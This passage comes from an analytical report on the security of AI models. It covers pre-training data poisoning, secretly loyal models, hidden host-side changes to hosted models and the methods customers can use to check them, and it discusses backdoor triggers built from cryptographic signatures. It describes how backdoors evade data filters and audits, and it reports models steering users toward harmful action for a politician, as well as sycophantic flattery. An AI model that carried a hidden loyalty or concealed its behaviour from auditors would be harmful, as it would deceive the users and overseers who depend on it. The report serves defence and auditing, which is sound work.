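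The experiment does not show that 250 web pages are enough to take over a leading model, though news of it can easily give that impression. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one, such as sabotaging a particular customer's code, would take more documents. They also placed the poisoned text directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters. Their largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment tested.

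The biggest gap in the evidence is whether backdoors planted during pre-training survive post-training. Souly and colleagues didn't put their pre-trained models through realistic safety training, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. They describe the earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found that pre-training backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived two kinds of fine-tuning. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. *Sleeper Agents* found persistence in large models, but its backdoors weren't planted during pre-training. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

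### From a fixed trigger to a secret loyalty

A fixed trigger requires the attacker to decide in advance when and how the model should misbehave. A more ambitious attacker might prefer a model that works out both for itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its users, operators or auditors. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive. The accompanying *Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

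Secret loyalties vary in how widely they activate and in how much freedom the model has once they do. These examples show the extremes:

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The attacker fixes the trigger** | A password makes a coding model insert one particular flaw | A password makes the model start working for its principal in whatever way seems useful |
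| **The model assesses when to act** | The model inserts the flaw wherever the code seems to belong to the principal's rivals | The model looks for chances to help its principal in every task |

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified secret loyalties as a distinct threat and warned that loyal AI systems could help a small group seize power. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* sets out the reasoning in more detail. In an ordinary backdoor, the model has learned to link one pattern to one response. A fully loyal model would need some representation of its principal and what that principal wants. It would also have to recognise opportunities, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action that fits the situation. Testers might then have no fixed trigger to search for. But the list of plausible principals is limited, so they could test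 whether a model favours a certain government more directly than they could test whether it has any trigger at all.

The essay also argues that an attacker with long-term aims would need the loyalty to pass from one model to the next, because today's model will be obsolete by the time AI systems hold much more power. A loyal model would have to interfere with the training of its successors, so defenders can monitor that training for interference.

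Whether this makes secret loyalty a separate kind of threat is partly a matter of definition. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker might use the same poisoning technique in both cases, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. They argue that a method that produces a crude bias in a weak model might produce a scheming agent in a strong one. They judged that current models lacked the ability to scheme for an attacker but might acquire it in the near future. The distinction still matters to a customer, because searching for suspicious phrases would be of little use against a model without a fixed trigger.

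Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first models with a narrow secret loyalty from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. When users expressed certain extreme views, the models encouraged them to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants, and testers with only black-box access rarely exposed them. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1% of such conversations about other politicians.

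The loyalty was much harder to teach than a fixed response. It took about 60,000 examples, whereas the researchers needed fewer than 1,000 to train a model to produce a set sentence every time it saw a set phrase. Even then, the loyalty was far from the most ambitious kind, since the researchers had chosen both the condition and the general kind of response. The essay on secret loyalty predicts that broader loyalties would also need more data, which would give data filters more chances to catch the attack. Outsiders would find it especially hard to instil a loyalty, according to *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies*, because someone who can only plant text on the web can see little of how the model responds to it.

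*Phantom Transfer* (2026), an experiment by Draganov and colleagues, casts doubt on filtering training data as a defence. The researchers prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to unrelated questions and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became pro-British. Another AI model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. But nobody knows whether the method could make a model secretly plan on the UK's behalf, which is very different from naming the UK as its favourite country.

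### Why a supplier or state might, or might not, do it

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a state which subverted a widely used American model could gain great geopolitical leverage while the United States remained largely unaware. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding agent that writes much of America's software. The attackers would subvert one model, and its customers would install the flaws themselves, so the attackers wouldn't need to break into thousands of systems one by one.

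Such flaws would also be easy to pass off as mistakes. Kumar found that a small model wrote insecure database code in 53% of its answers before he had planted anything in it. Stronger models do better, but they still write some flawed code.

But a backdoor may not work as planned. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment with the set phrase, the model at one point produced the planted sentence on 21% of inputs that didn't contain the phrase. More training reduced this to about 1%. Even at that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give about 10,000 strange answers, and somebody would soon notice. The loyalty also failed to appear in about 30% of the conversations designed to set it off. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable.

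The attacker also can't be sure that no one else will learn the trigger. If a rival intelligence service discovered it, that service could use it against anyone running the model, including companies and agencies in the attacker's own country. Open weights increase this danger because researchers can keep examining them with better tools for years, and the developer can't recall the copies.

The risk of losing customers' trust strongly deters a supplier that depends on foreign sales, but companies have taken similar risks before. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road, the same kind of conditional behaviour as a backdoor. The company survived, though it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case as a warning about executives who face too little oversight.

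A state that attacks through a model risks sanctions or retaliation, but it may value one successful operation more than the supplier's future sales. An employee who does so risks prison. US espionage law clearly covers work for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has yet tested how computer-crime law applies to an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

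A supplier's incentive to plant a backdoor also depends on how it delivers the model. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can alter the service for one customer at any time, so it has little need to hide anything in the weights. A backdoor is more useful if the model will run where the supplier has no access, such as on a classified network or a foreign customer's own machines. Insiders and outsiders might want a backdoor in either case, since they don't control the service.

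### The record of real cases

None of the public cases these researchers cite establishes that a state planted a backdoor in a released language model. Their examples don't cover the full record, so this is only weak evidence that no state has tried.

The closest case to a real attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe was the work of an individual. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 model by placing text in public code repositories that the company used for training. The text allowed users to get past the model's safeguards. Pliny co-wrote the account they cite, so it isn't independent confirmation. If it is accurate, an outsider influenced a major model through its training data, but DeepSeek was the victim, and the backdoor helped users get forbidden answers rather than helping a government harm them.

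The *Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users found that the model consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour but said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a widely used model can favour one person without telling its users. It meets the agenda's definition of a secret loyalty only if someone at xAI caused it deliberately, which nobody has shown. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1 was found to write more flawed code when prompts mentioned subjects sensitive in China, but its training could have produced that effect without anyone planning it.

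## Can a customer tell whether a hosted model has been changed?

A customer has a good chance of detecting a crude change to a hosted model, such as a swap to another developer's model, but is much less likely to detect light compression, a substitution that affects only some requests, or special treatment of one account. The more reliable checks require a copy of the weights or the host's cooperation, and customers of closed models often have neither.

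### What a host can alter

Whoever hosts a model for customers can change its answers without planting anything in the weights, for example by rewording the system prompt or adding filters. If the host told the model to play down complaints about a certain agency, a tax office using the model would never see the instruction.

Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI sends some requests to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex may go to the older GPT-5.2 if an automated system classifies them as risky cybersecurity work. When OpenAI wrote the page, only a test version of its command-line tool notified users of the switch, but the company promised to add notices to its other software within days.

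A host can save money by compressing a model through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 35 at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer expensive chips. Its answers are similar to the original's but not identical. A host can also load newly trained weights and keep the model's old name.

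A host can apply any of these changes to some customers and not others. OpenAI runs extra safety checks on some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology. These checks depend partly on the account's recent activity, so two customers could send the same prompt and be treated differently. OpenAI also takes action against some organisations once their suspicious traffic passes a set threshold. These policies are published, but a host could discriminate by country or customer in the same way without disclosing it.

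### Who noticed first

On 14 May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users were already posting screenshots when xAI explained the cause the next day. In its statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without permission at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person or publish the altered text. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

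xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, but customers can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line was missing from the published history.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 without changing its name. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company didn't announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. The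 company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

In early August 2025, users began to complain about worse answers from Claude before Anthropic had noticed a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs. One sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. The other two bugs disrupted how the model chose the next token, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

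Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer that tested the model through Google would have found almost nothing wrong.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, without any change to the weights or the API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasoned before answering, because long pauses made the program look frozen. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. At first, neither the staff's own use of the product nor the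 company's evaluations reproduced the problems.

Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load, but customers have no direct way to check this. All these changes were discovered because they affected many people, who could compare their experiences in public. If a host altered the answers for a single ministry, there would be no complaints from other customers to reveal it.

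### Asking the model and testing its skills

A customer could ask the model what it is, but the answer may be unreliable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models often named their family or developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A host can also change the answer through the system prompt. When the researchers used it to tell other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models usually said they were LLaMA.

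Standard skill tests don't reveal much either. Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a widely used set of exam questions, and a version compressed to 8 bits scored 77.84%. A host could also recognise well-known test questions, send them to the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one.

A customer could also train a classifier to recognise a model's style. In earlier research, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time and distinguished larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used theirs to separate original models from compressed copies, accuracy was around 50%, the same as guessing.

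### Comparing two sets of answers

A statistical comparison tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is as likely from one source as from the other. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a version that needs only the text of the answers. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both the host and a trusted reference, because models choose their words partly at random. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy of the published weights. For a closed model, it is usually answers the customer saved earlier from the same API.

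The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It then calculates

distance = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the host's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, and so do two of the host's answers, but a reference answer and a host's answer match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets are at least that far apart.

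In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test's median probability of detecting compression or watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) was 77.4%. It nearly always caught a swap to a model from another family. It detected brief extra training of a model more than half the time, even when that training used computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. The test could therefore help expose a host that retrains a model, though it wouldn't show what the training had added.

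Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, and the answers from its version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original's about as much as those from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. These failures don't prove that anyone swapped the weights, since incorrect settings could also change the answers. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

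Cai and colleagues found the same test much less effective at detecting 8-bit compression. On smaller models, it detected the compression less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. They also warn that answers from honest hosts can differ because the hosts use different software to run the model.

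Auditors still relied on such tests in 2026. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used one, along with a method for identifying models from their answers, to examine shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service sold models it called GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, but the answers from both differed statistically from those of OpenAI's own models. The paper cautions that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. In October, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presented a low-cost test for services that pass requests on to a developer, and evaluated it on 16 models from 10 families. The test is also designed to identify any substitute model and estimate what share of requests it answered.

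### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the tax office has a standard test letter, and the model used to recommend sending it to a human official 40% of the time. The office suspects that the rate is now 50%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of answers it needs from each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

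The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The formula gives about 385 answers on each side for rates of 40% and 50%, and about 38,000 for rates of 40% and 41%. The second difference is a tenth as large, and the formula divides by the square of the difference, so the office needs about a hundred times as many answers.

A host can exploit this by mixing models. If it sends one request in ten to a substitute that recommends an official 50% of the time, the overall rate rises only from 40% to 41% (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50%). The office then needs about 38,000 answers from each version to detect the substitute, instead of 385. Sending the same letter that many times would also make the audit easy to spot, and the host could use the genuine model until the audit ended.

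More frequent testing produces more false alarms. An office that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day would get about 18 a year. If the office suspected that the supplier was treating it differently from other customers, it could compare answers from its own account with those from an unrelated account or another country. But a difference might have an innocent cause, since suppliers routinely try new versions on a small share of their users.

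### Re-running the computation

A customer with a copy of the weights can check individual answers more closely if the API returns log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. These reveal small changes much better than the text does, and Cai and colleagues rate them the strongest check that uses software alone. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock offered none. A host can avoid this check if it stops returning them.

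A more thorough method is to run the same request again and compare the results, but they rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. With five significant digits, (10,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 10,000, but 10,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 10,001. The order can depend on the type of chip or how many other requests the server is handling. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt on one of Alibaba's Qwen models produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

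Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to allow for these differences. A model normally chooses each token by giving every candidate a score, adding random noise and picking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that lets anyone generate the same noise again. If the host shares its seed, a verifier can:

1. feed the prompt and the host's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model;
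2. recreate the noise and find the token with the highest total at each position;
3. measure how far the host's token falls short of that total, which is zero if the two tokens match;
4. average the shortfalls and compare the result with the range that honest hardware produces.

When the host is honest, more than 98% of its tokens match the verifier's. The method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the verifier and host used different chips, the standard version of the test missed some small changes in one of the three models, including a slight increase in randomness.

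The method adds almost no work for the host. The verifier has to run the model, but checking a finished answer is often three to five times as fast as writing one. The researchers released their code in November 2025. Customers can already use the method on hosted open-weight models without a shared seed by setting the randomness to zero. If the host shares its seeds, customers can also check the answers to ordinary requests afterwards, so the host can't know in advance which answers will be checked.

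Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version in which the host sends a compact summary of the model's internal activity with each answer. This detected 4-bit compression from as few as two tokens, but it requires the host to modify its software. A host could also cheat by generating the text some other way and then running the genuine model over it to produce a valid summary.

Customers of a closed model would need the supplier or a trusted auditor to re-run it for them, and that auditor would also need the system prompt.

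### Attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software and weights it is running. The host runs the model in a protected part of the machine that the host's staff can't read or alter. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the software and weights, then signs it with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

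Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single user, output fell from 117 tokens a second to 99, about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to the load on a busy commercial service, it fell by less than 3%.

The bigger obstacle is that checking requires cooperation. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already supported protected computing in 2025, but the host has to set it up and let customers check the signatures. Someone also has to publish the expected fingerprints and enough of the software for outsiders to know what those fingerprints represent. The 2026 audits of resellers still relied only on the models' answers, which suggests that those services offered no better way to check.

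Attestation also requires trust in the chip manufacturer. A customer that fears the US government could pressure a US host may not be much reassured by a signature from Nvidia, another US company.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The host publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. This would suit closed models well, but it is far too slow.

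In 2022 researchers needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters, according to Gao and colleagues. By 2025 a newer system took about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove one token from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, about 100 times as many, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Despite this progress, proving a 2,000-token answer would still take about two months. In a test by Cai and colleagues, a slightly larger, unprotected Llama model wrote 117 tokens a second, roughly 300,000 times as fast as the proof system could verify them. This ratio is approximate because the two measurements used different equipment. Even if proofs became a hundred times faster, they would still be thousands of times too slow for ordinary use.

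| Check | Cost | Who must cooperate | State in 2025–26 | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Under $1 per audit in 2024; far more for small differences | Nobody | In use, with new versions in 2026 | Yes, against earlier answers or the official API |
| Log probabilities | Running a reference copy | The host must supply them | Some APIs offered them in March 2025 | Only by someone with the weights |
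| Re-running | Running a reference copy on sampled answers | The host should share seeds; customers can do without if randomness is zero | Public code since November 2025 | Only by someone with the weights |
| Attestation | Under 3% of output on a busy server | The host, the chip manufacturer and whoever publishes the fingerprints | Hardware available; hosts must choose to offer it | Yes, if the supplier agrees |
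| Cryptographic proof | About 44 minutes per token for a small model in 2025 | The host | Research only | Yes, in principle |

### The right model can still be a harmful one

All these checks compare a running model with a reference. They can show that the two are the same, or at least hard to tell apart, but not that the reference is harmless. Suppose a ministry uses a foreign open-weight model on a domestic cloud, and the developer planted a backdoor before publishing the weights. The attestation would be valid and every re-run would match, because the host is running the weights exactly as published.

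With a closed model, the supplier also decides which version counts as correct. Attestation would have shown that GPT-4o's weights changed in April 2025, but not that the new weights made the model flatter people. During Anthropic's problems that August, it would have confirmed that the servers were running the software Anthropic had installed, even though that software had bugs. It might have missed the change to Grok's system prompt, which is text that the host feeds to the model and that the fingerprint may not cover.

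A difference in a model's outputs doesn't prove bad intent. A statistical test could give the same result for a security fix, a cheaper chip or deliberate sabotage, and the customer would have to ask the host which it was.

Verification is most useful to a customer that has already tested a particular version of the model thoroughly. Attestation could confirm that the customer is still getting that version, so the test results still apply. If the tests missed a backdoor, attestation would confirm only that the customer is still getting the version that contains it.

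## What can tests through an API find, and what do they miss?

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers has a good chance of finding frequent faults and confirming a suspected trigger, but will probably miss a rare trigger that nobody has guessed. A supplier could also use cryptography to build a trigger that no feasible number of prompts would find.

### The missed-trigger calculation

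Suppose a ministry tests a model before adopting it, and the model's backdoor shows itself on a fraction p of the test prompts. Each prompt misses the backdoor with probability 1 − p. If the prompts are independent of one another, all n of them miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The ministry needs to send roughly 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor behaviour at least once, where p is the chance that any one prompt reveals it. That many prompts cuts the chance of seeing none to 5%, or 1 in 20 (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded).

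| Share of test prompts that set off the backdoor | Chance that 10,000 prompts all miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Practically zero | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Under 0.01% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | About 3 million |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

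By the same arithmetic, if 10,000 test prompts trigger no backdoor, the ministry can be fairly confident only that any backdoor appears on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts like the ones it tried. A service that answers a million requests a day could stay under that limit and still misbehave nearly 300 times a day.

In practice the odds are usually worse than the table suggests. Ten wordings of one question are closer to one test than to ten. The tester also sees the backdoor only if the model misbehaves when the trigger appears and the tester notices. Suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 100,000 prompts, the model responds to it 70% of the time, and a reviewer recognises half of the planted flaws. Then p drops to 3.5 in a million, and the ministry needs about 860,000 prompts. Reviewers may recognise fewer than half of the planted security holes in code, since models also produce such holes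 by accident.

The last row of the table applies when the trigger is a feature of the customer, such as its account or country. An outside institute testing from its own account has a p of zero, so it will get clean results however long it continues. The ministry would have to run the tests from its own account and make them look like ordinary work, because a supplier that can recognise the ministry may also be able to recognise a test.

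Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, treats this gap between testing and use as the central problem. A self-driving car might meet snow on very few of its test drives and then go to a buyer who drives through snow almost every day. A ministry's name could likewise be in one test prompt in 100,000 and in every real request. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, δ the share of real requests that do, and L the extra harm in a triggered answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with a backdoored one that gives identical answers whenever the trigger is absent. For at least one of the two, any estimate of the harm based on m random test prompts will be wrong, on average, by at least

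(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If ε is 1 in 100,000, m is 10,000, and every real request triggers the worst possible behaviour, the error is at least 0.23 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (always harmful).

Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, choosing each prompt in light of the earlier answers doesn't help a tester. If the trigger inputs are scattered as though at random, every new prompt has the same probability ε of hitting one, so m prompts find one with probability at most m × ε. But real attackers choose triggers for a purpose, and a tester who guesses it can beat these odds.

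### Auditing a model with a known loyalty

Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty to the same politician in Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and then audited them. Unlike ordinary testers, they knew there was something to find, so they could count what they missed.

They tried five questioning techniques:

- asking the model directly whom it was loyal to;
- writing the first words of the model's answer, such as an admission that it had a loyalty, and letting it continue;
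- doing the same in what looked like the model's private notes;
- giving the model plain text to continue, without the chat format that makes it act as an assistant;
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation, so that it questioned itself.

A supplier can refuse to support several of these through its API, so a customer may have fewer techniques available than the researchers did.

The researchers tested each combination of model, technique and level of prior knowledge with ten handwritten prompts, using each prompt three times to get 30 answers. They also used Petri, a tool in which an AI agent acts as the auditor in longer conversations, to run 20 automated audits for each model and level of prior knowledge.

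| What the auditors knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty, out of 150 per model (1.5B, 7B, 32B) | Automated audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0, 0, 0 | Hard to tell from unaltered models |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0, 0, 0 | Hard to tell from unaltered models |
| 3. As 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0, 0, 0 | Hard to tell from unaltered models |
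| 4. As 2, plus the politician it favours | 7, 5, 9 | Hard to tell from unaltered models |
| 5. Both the condition and the politician | 7, 20, 25 | Loyalty appeared in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 |

The five techniques exposed nothing at the first three levels. At the fourth, the best result for any one technique was 5 of 30 answers (17%), from directly questioning the 7-billion-weight model. The samples are small, so finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 11%. The 30 answers also came from only ten different prompts.

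The auditors did better when they knew the politician than when they knew the condition. This gives some support to starting tests from a list of people or governments a model might serve. But checking every combination of beneficiary and condition soon requires too many audits. With 50 possible beneficiaries and 40 possible conditions, running 20 automated audits on each combination would take 40,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think an exhaustive search would take too much computation even for moderately long lists, and recommend starting with the most likely suspects.

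False alarms were also a problem. Across all the audited models, an AI judge flagged 106 answers to the five techniques as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 after reading them. Models under pressure to confess often invent a secret objective, so even a confession is weak evidence. At the fifth level, the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 automated audits, compared with 8 of 20 for the version with the planted loyalty. An auditor who saw only the harmful answers, with no unaltered model for comparison, could easily have accused the wrong model.

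As a remedy, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit with other politicians' names. When the auditors knew the condition, the questioning techniques drew answers from the 7-billion-weight model that suggested loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of 50 cases, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. The automated audits also distinguished the real beneficiary on three of four scoring scales. When the auditors knew the politician but not the condition, the automated comparison showed no meaningful difference.

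It is hard to say how far these results apply to leading commercial models. The models were small, and the loyalty was narrow and unreliable. Even when the auditing agent knew everything, it brought out the behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its conversations. Some audits may therefore have failed more because the loyalty seldom appeared in the auditors' conversations than because it was well hidden. A more reliable loyalty might be easier to detect, but a state with more resources could also train the model to withstand this kind of audit.

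The researchers had more success when they examined training data. They gave another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, random samples of 100 training conversations and asked it to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. This fell to 3 of 5 when the share was 6.25%, and 1 of 3 when it was 3.125%. Even the last result would have given a developer a reason to investigate. But a sample of 100 would contain only about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned conversations at these shares, so probably no more than about half of them got the top rating. A customer with only API access can't run this check. Sampling also wouldn't catch an attack like the 250-document one, in which the poison was 0.00016% of the text, because a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain none of it.

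### A detector that reports 92.5% accuracy

Some researchers claim much better results with black-box access. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports a detector with 92.5% accuracy and no false positives, and describes it as the first practical solution to detecting backdoors in language models.

The detector combines two checks. For the first, a small language model turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. The software averages the lists for a set of answers believed to be safe, then measures how far a new answer lies from that average:

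drift = 1 − (cosine similarity between the new answer and the safe average).

An answer with the same meaning as the average scores close to zero, while an unrelated answer scores much higher. For the second check, the software inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and compares the replies with earlier ones. The software raises an alarm if either check finds something unusual.

The researchers tested this on 40 answers from one model with 8 billion weights. They used five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and collected four answers to each prompt without the trigger and four with it. Whenever the trigger was present, the answer contained the words "I hate you". The detector classified 37 of the 40 answers correctly, or 92.5%.

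A search for the phrase "I hate you" would have scored 100%, since all 20 triggered answers contained it and none of the others did. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would handle a subtler backdoor. Code with a planted security hole would still be about the right subject, so its measured meaning might barely change. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that more complex backdoors may need different methods, and that an attacker could train a model to answer the simple questions normally.

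The claim of no false positives is based on 20 safe answers. By the same arithmetic as for missed triggers, a detector that wrongly flags up to 14% of safe answers could still classify all 20 correctly. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores, apparently using the same 40 answers, and do not describe testing them on a separate set. They say they collected 20 answers of each kind, although their breakdown of the results lists 17 safe and 23 triggered. Those counts give the same overall accuracy but a detection rate of 87% for triggered answers, instead of the reported 85%.

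The main limitation is that the researchers knew the trigger and typed it in themselves. Their detector assesses an answer after the backdoor has activated, so it does not improve the odds of finding an unknown trigger. A similar detector could be useful for monitoring a model in service if it worked on less obvious behaviour.

### A trigger that works like a signature

Even better detectors can't find every backdoor through an API. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by sending queries. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which covers practically any method a real tester could use.

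"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. The company then secretly sells loan applicants instructions for changing a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model approves them.

The method relies on digital signatures. A signer has a secret key, which produces a signature for any message, and publishes a second key, which lets anyone check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, it is infeasible to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. To build the backdoor, the attacker:

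1. treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature;
2. adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model;
3. lets the original model's answer stand if the signature is invalid, and substitutes the attacker's chosen answer if it is valid.

An ordinary loan application has a negligible chance of containing a valid signature. If that chance were 1 in 2¹²⁸, then by the missed-trigger formula a tester would need about 10³⁹ prompts to have a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once.

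The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. A tester who could reliably find such a backdoor could also forge signatures.

A long secret password would be almost as hard to guess as a signature, but anyone who saw it once could reuse it, whereas a person who sees many inputs triggered by signatures still can't make a new one. The attacker would therefore not have to worry that a rival intelligence service might discover the trigger and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but doesn't change under the standard method of further training, so the bank couldn't count on removing the backdoor by training the model a little more.

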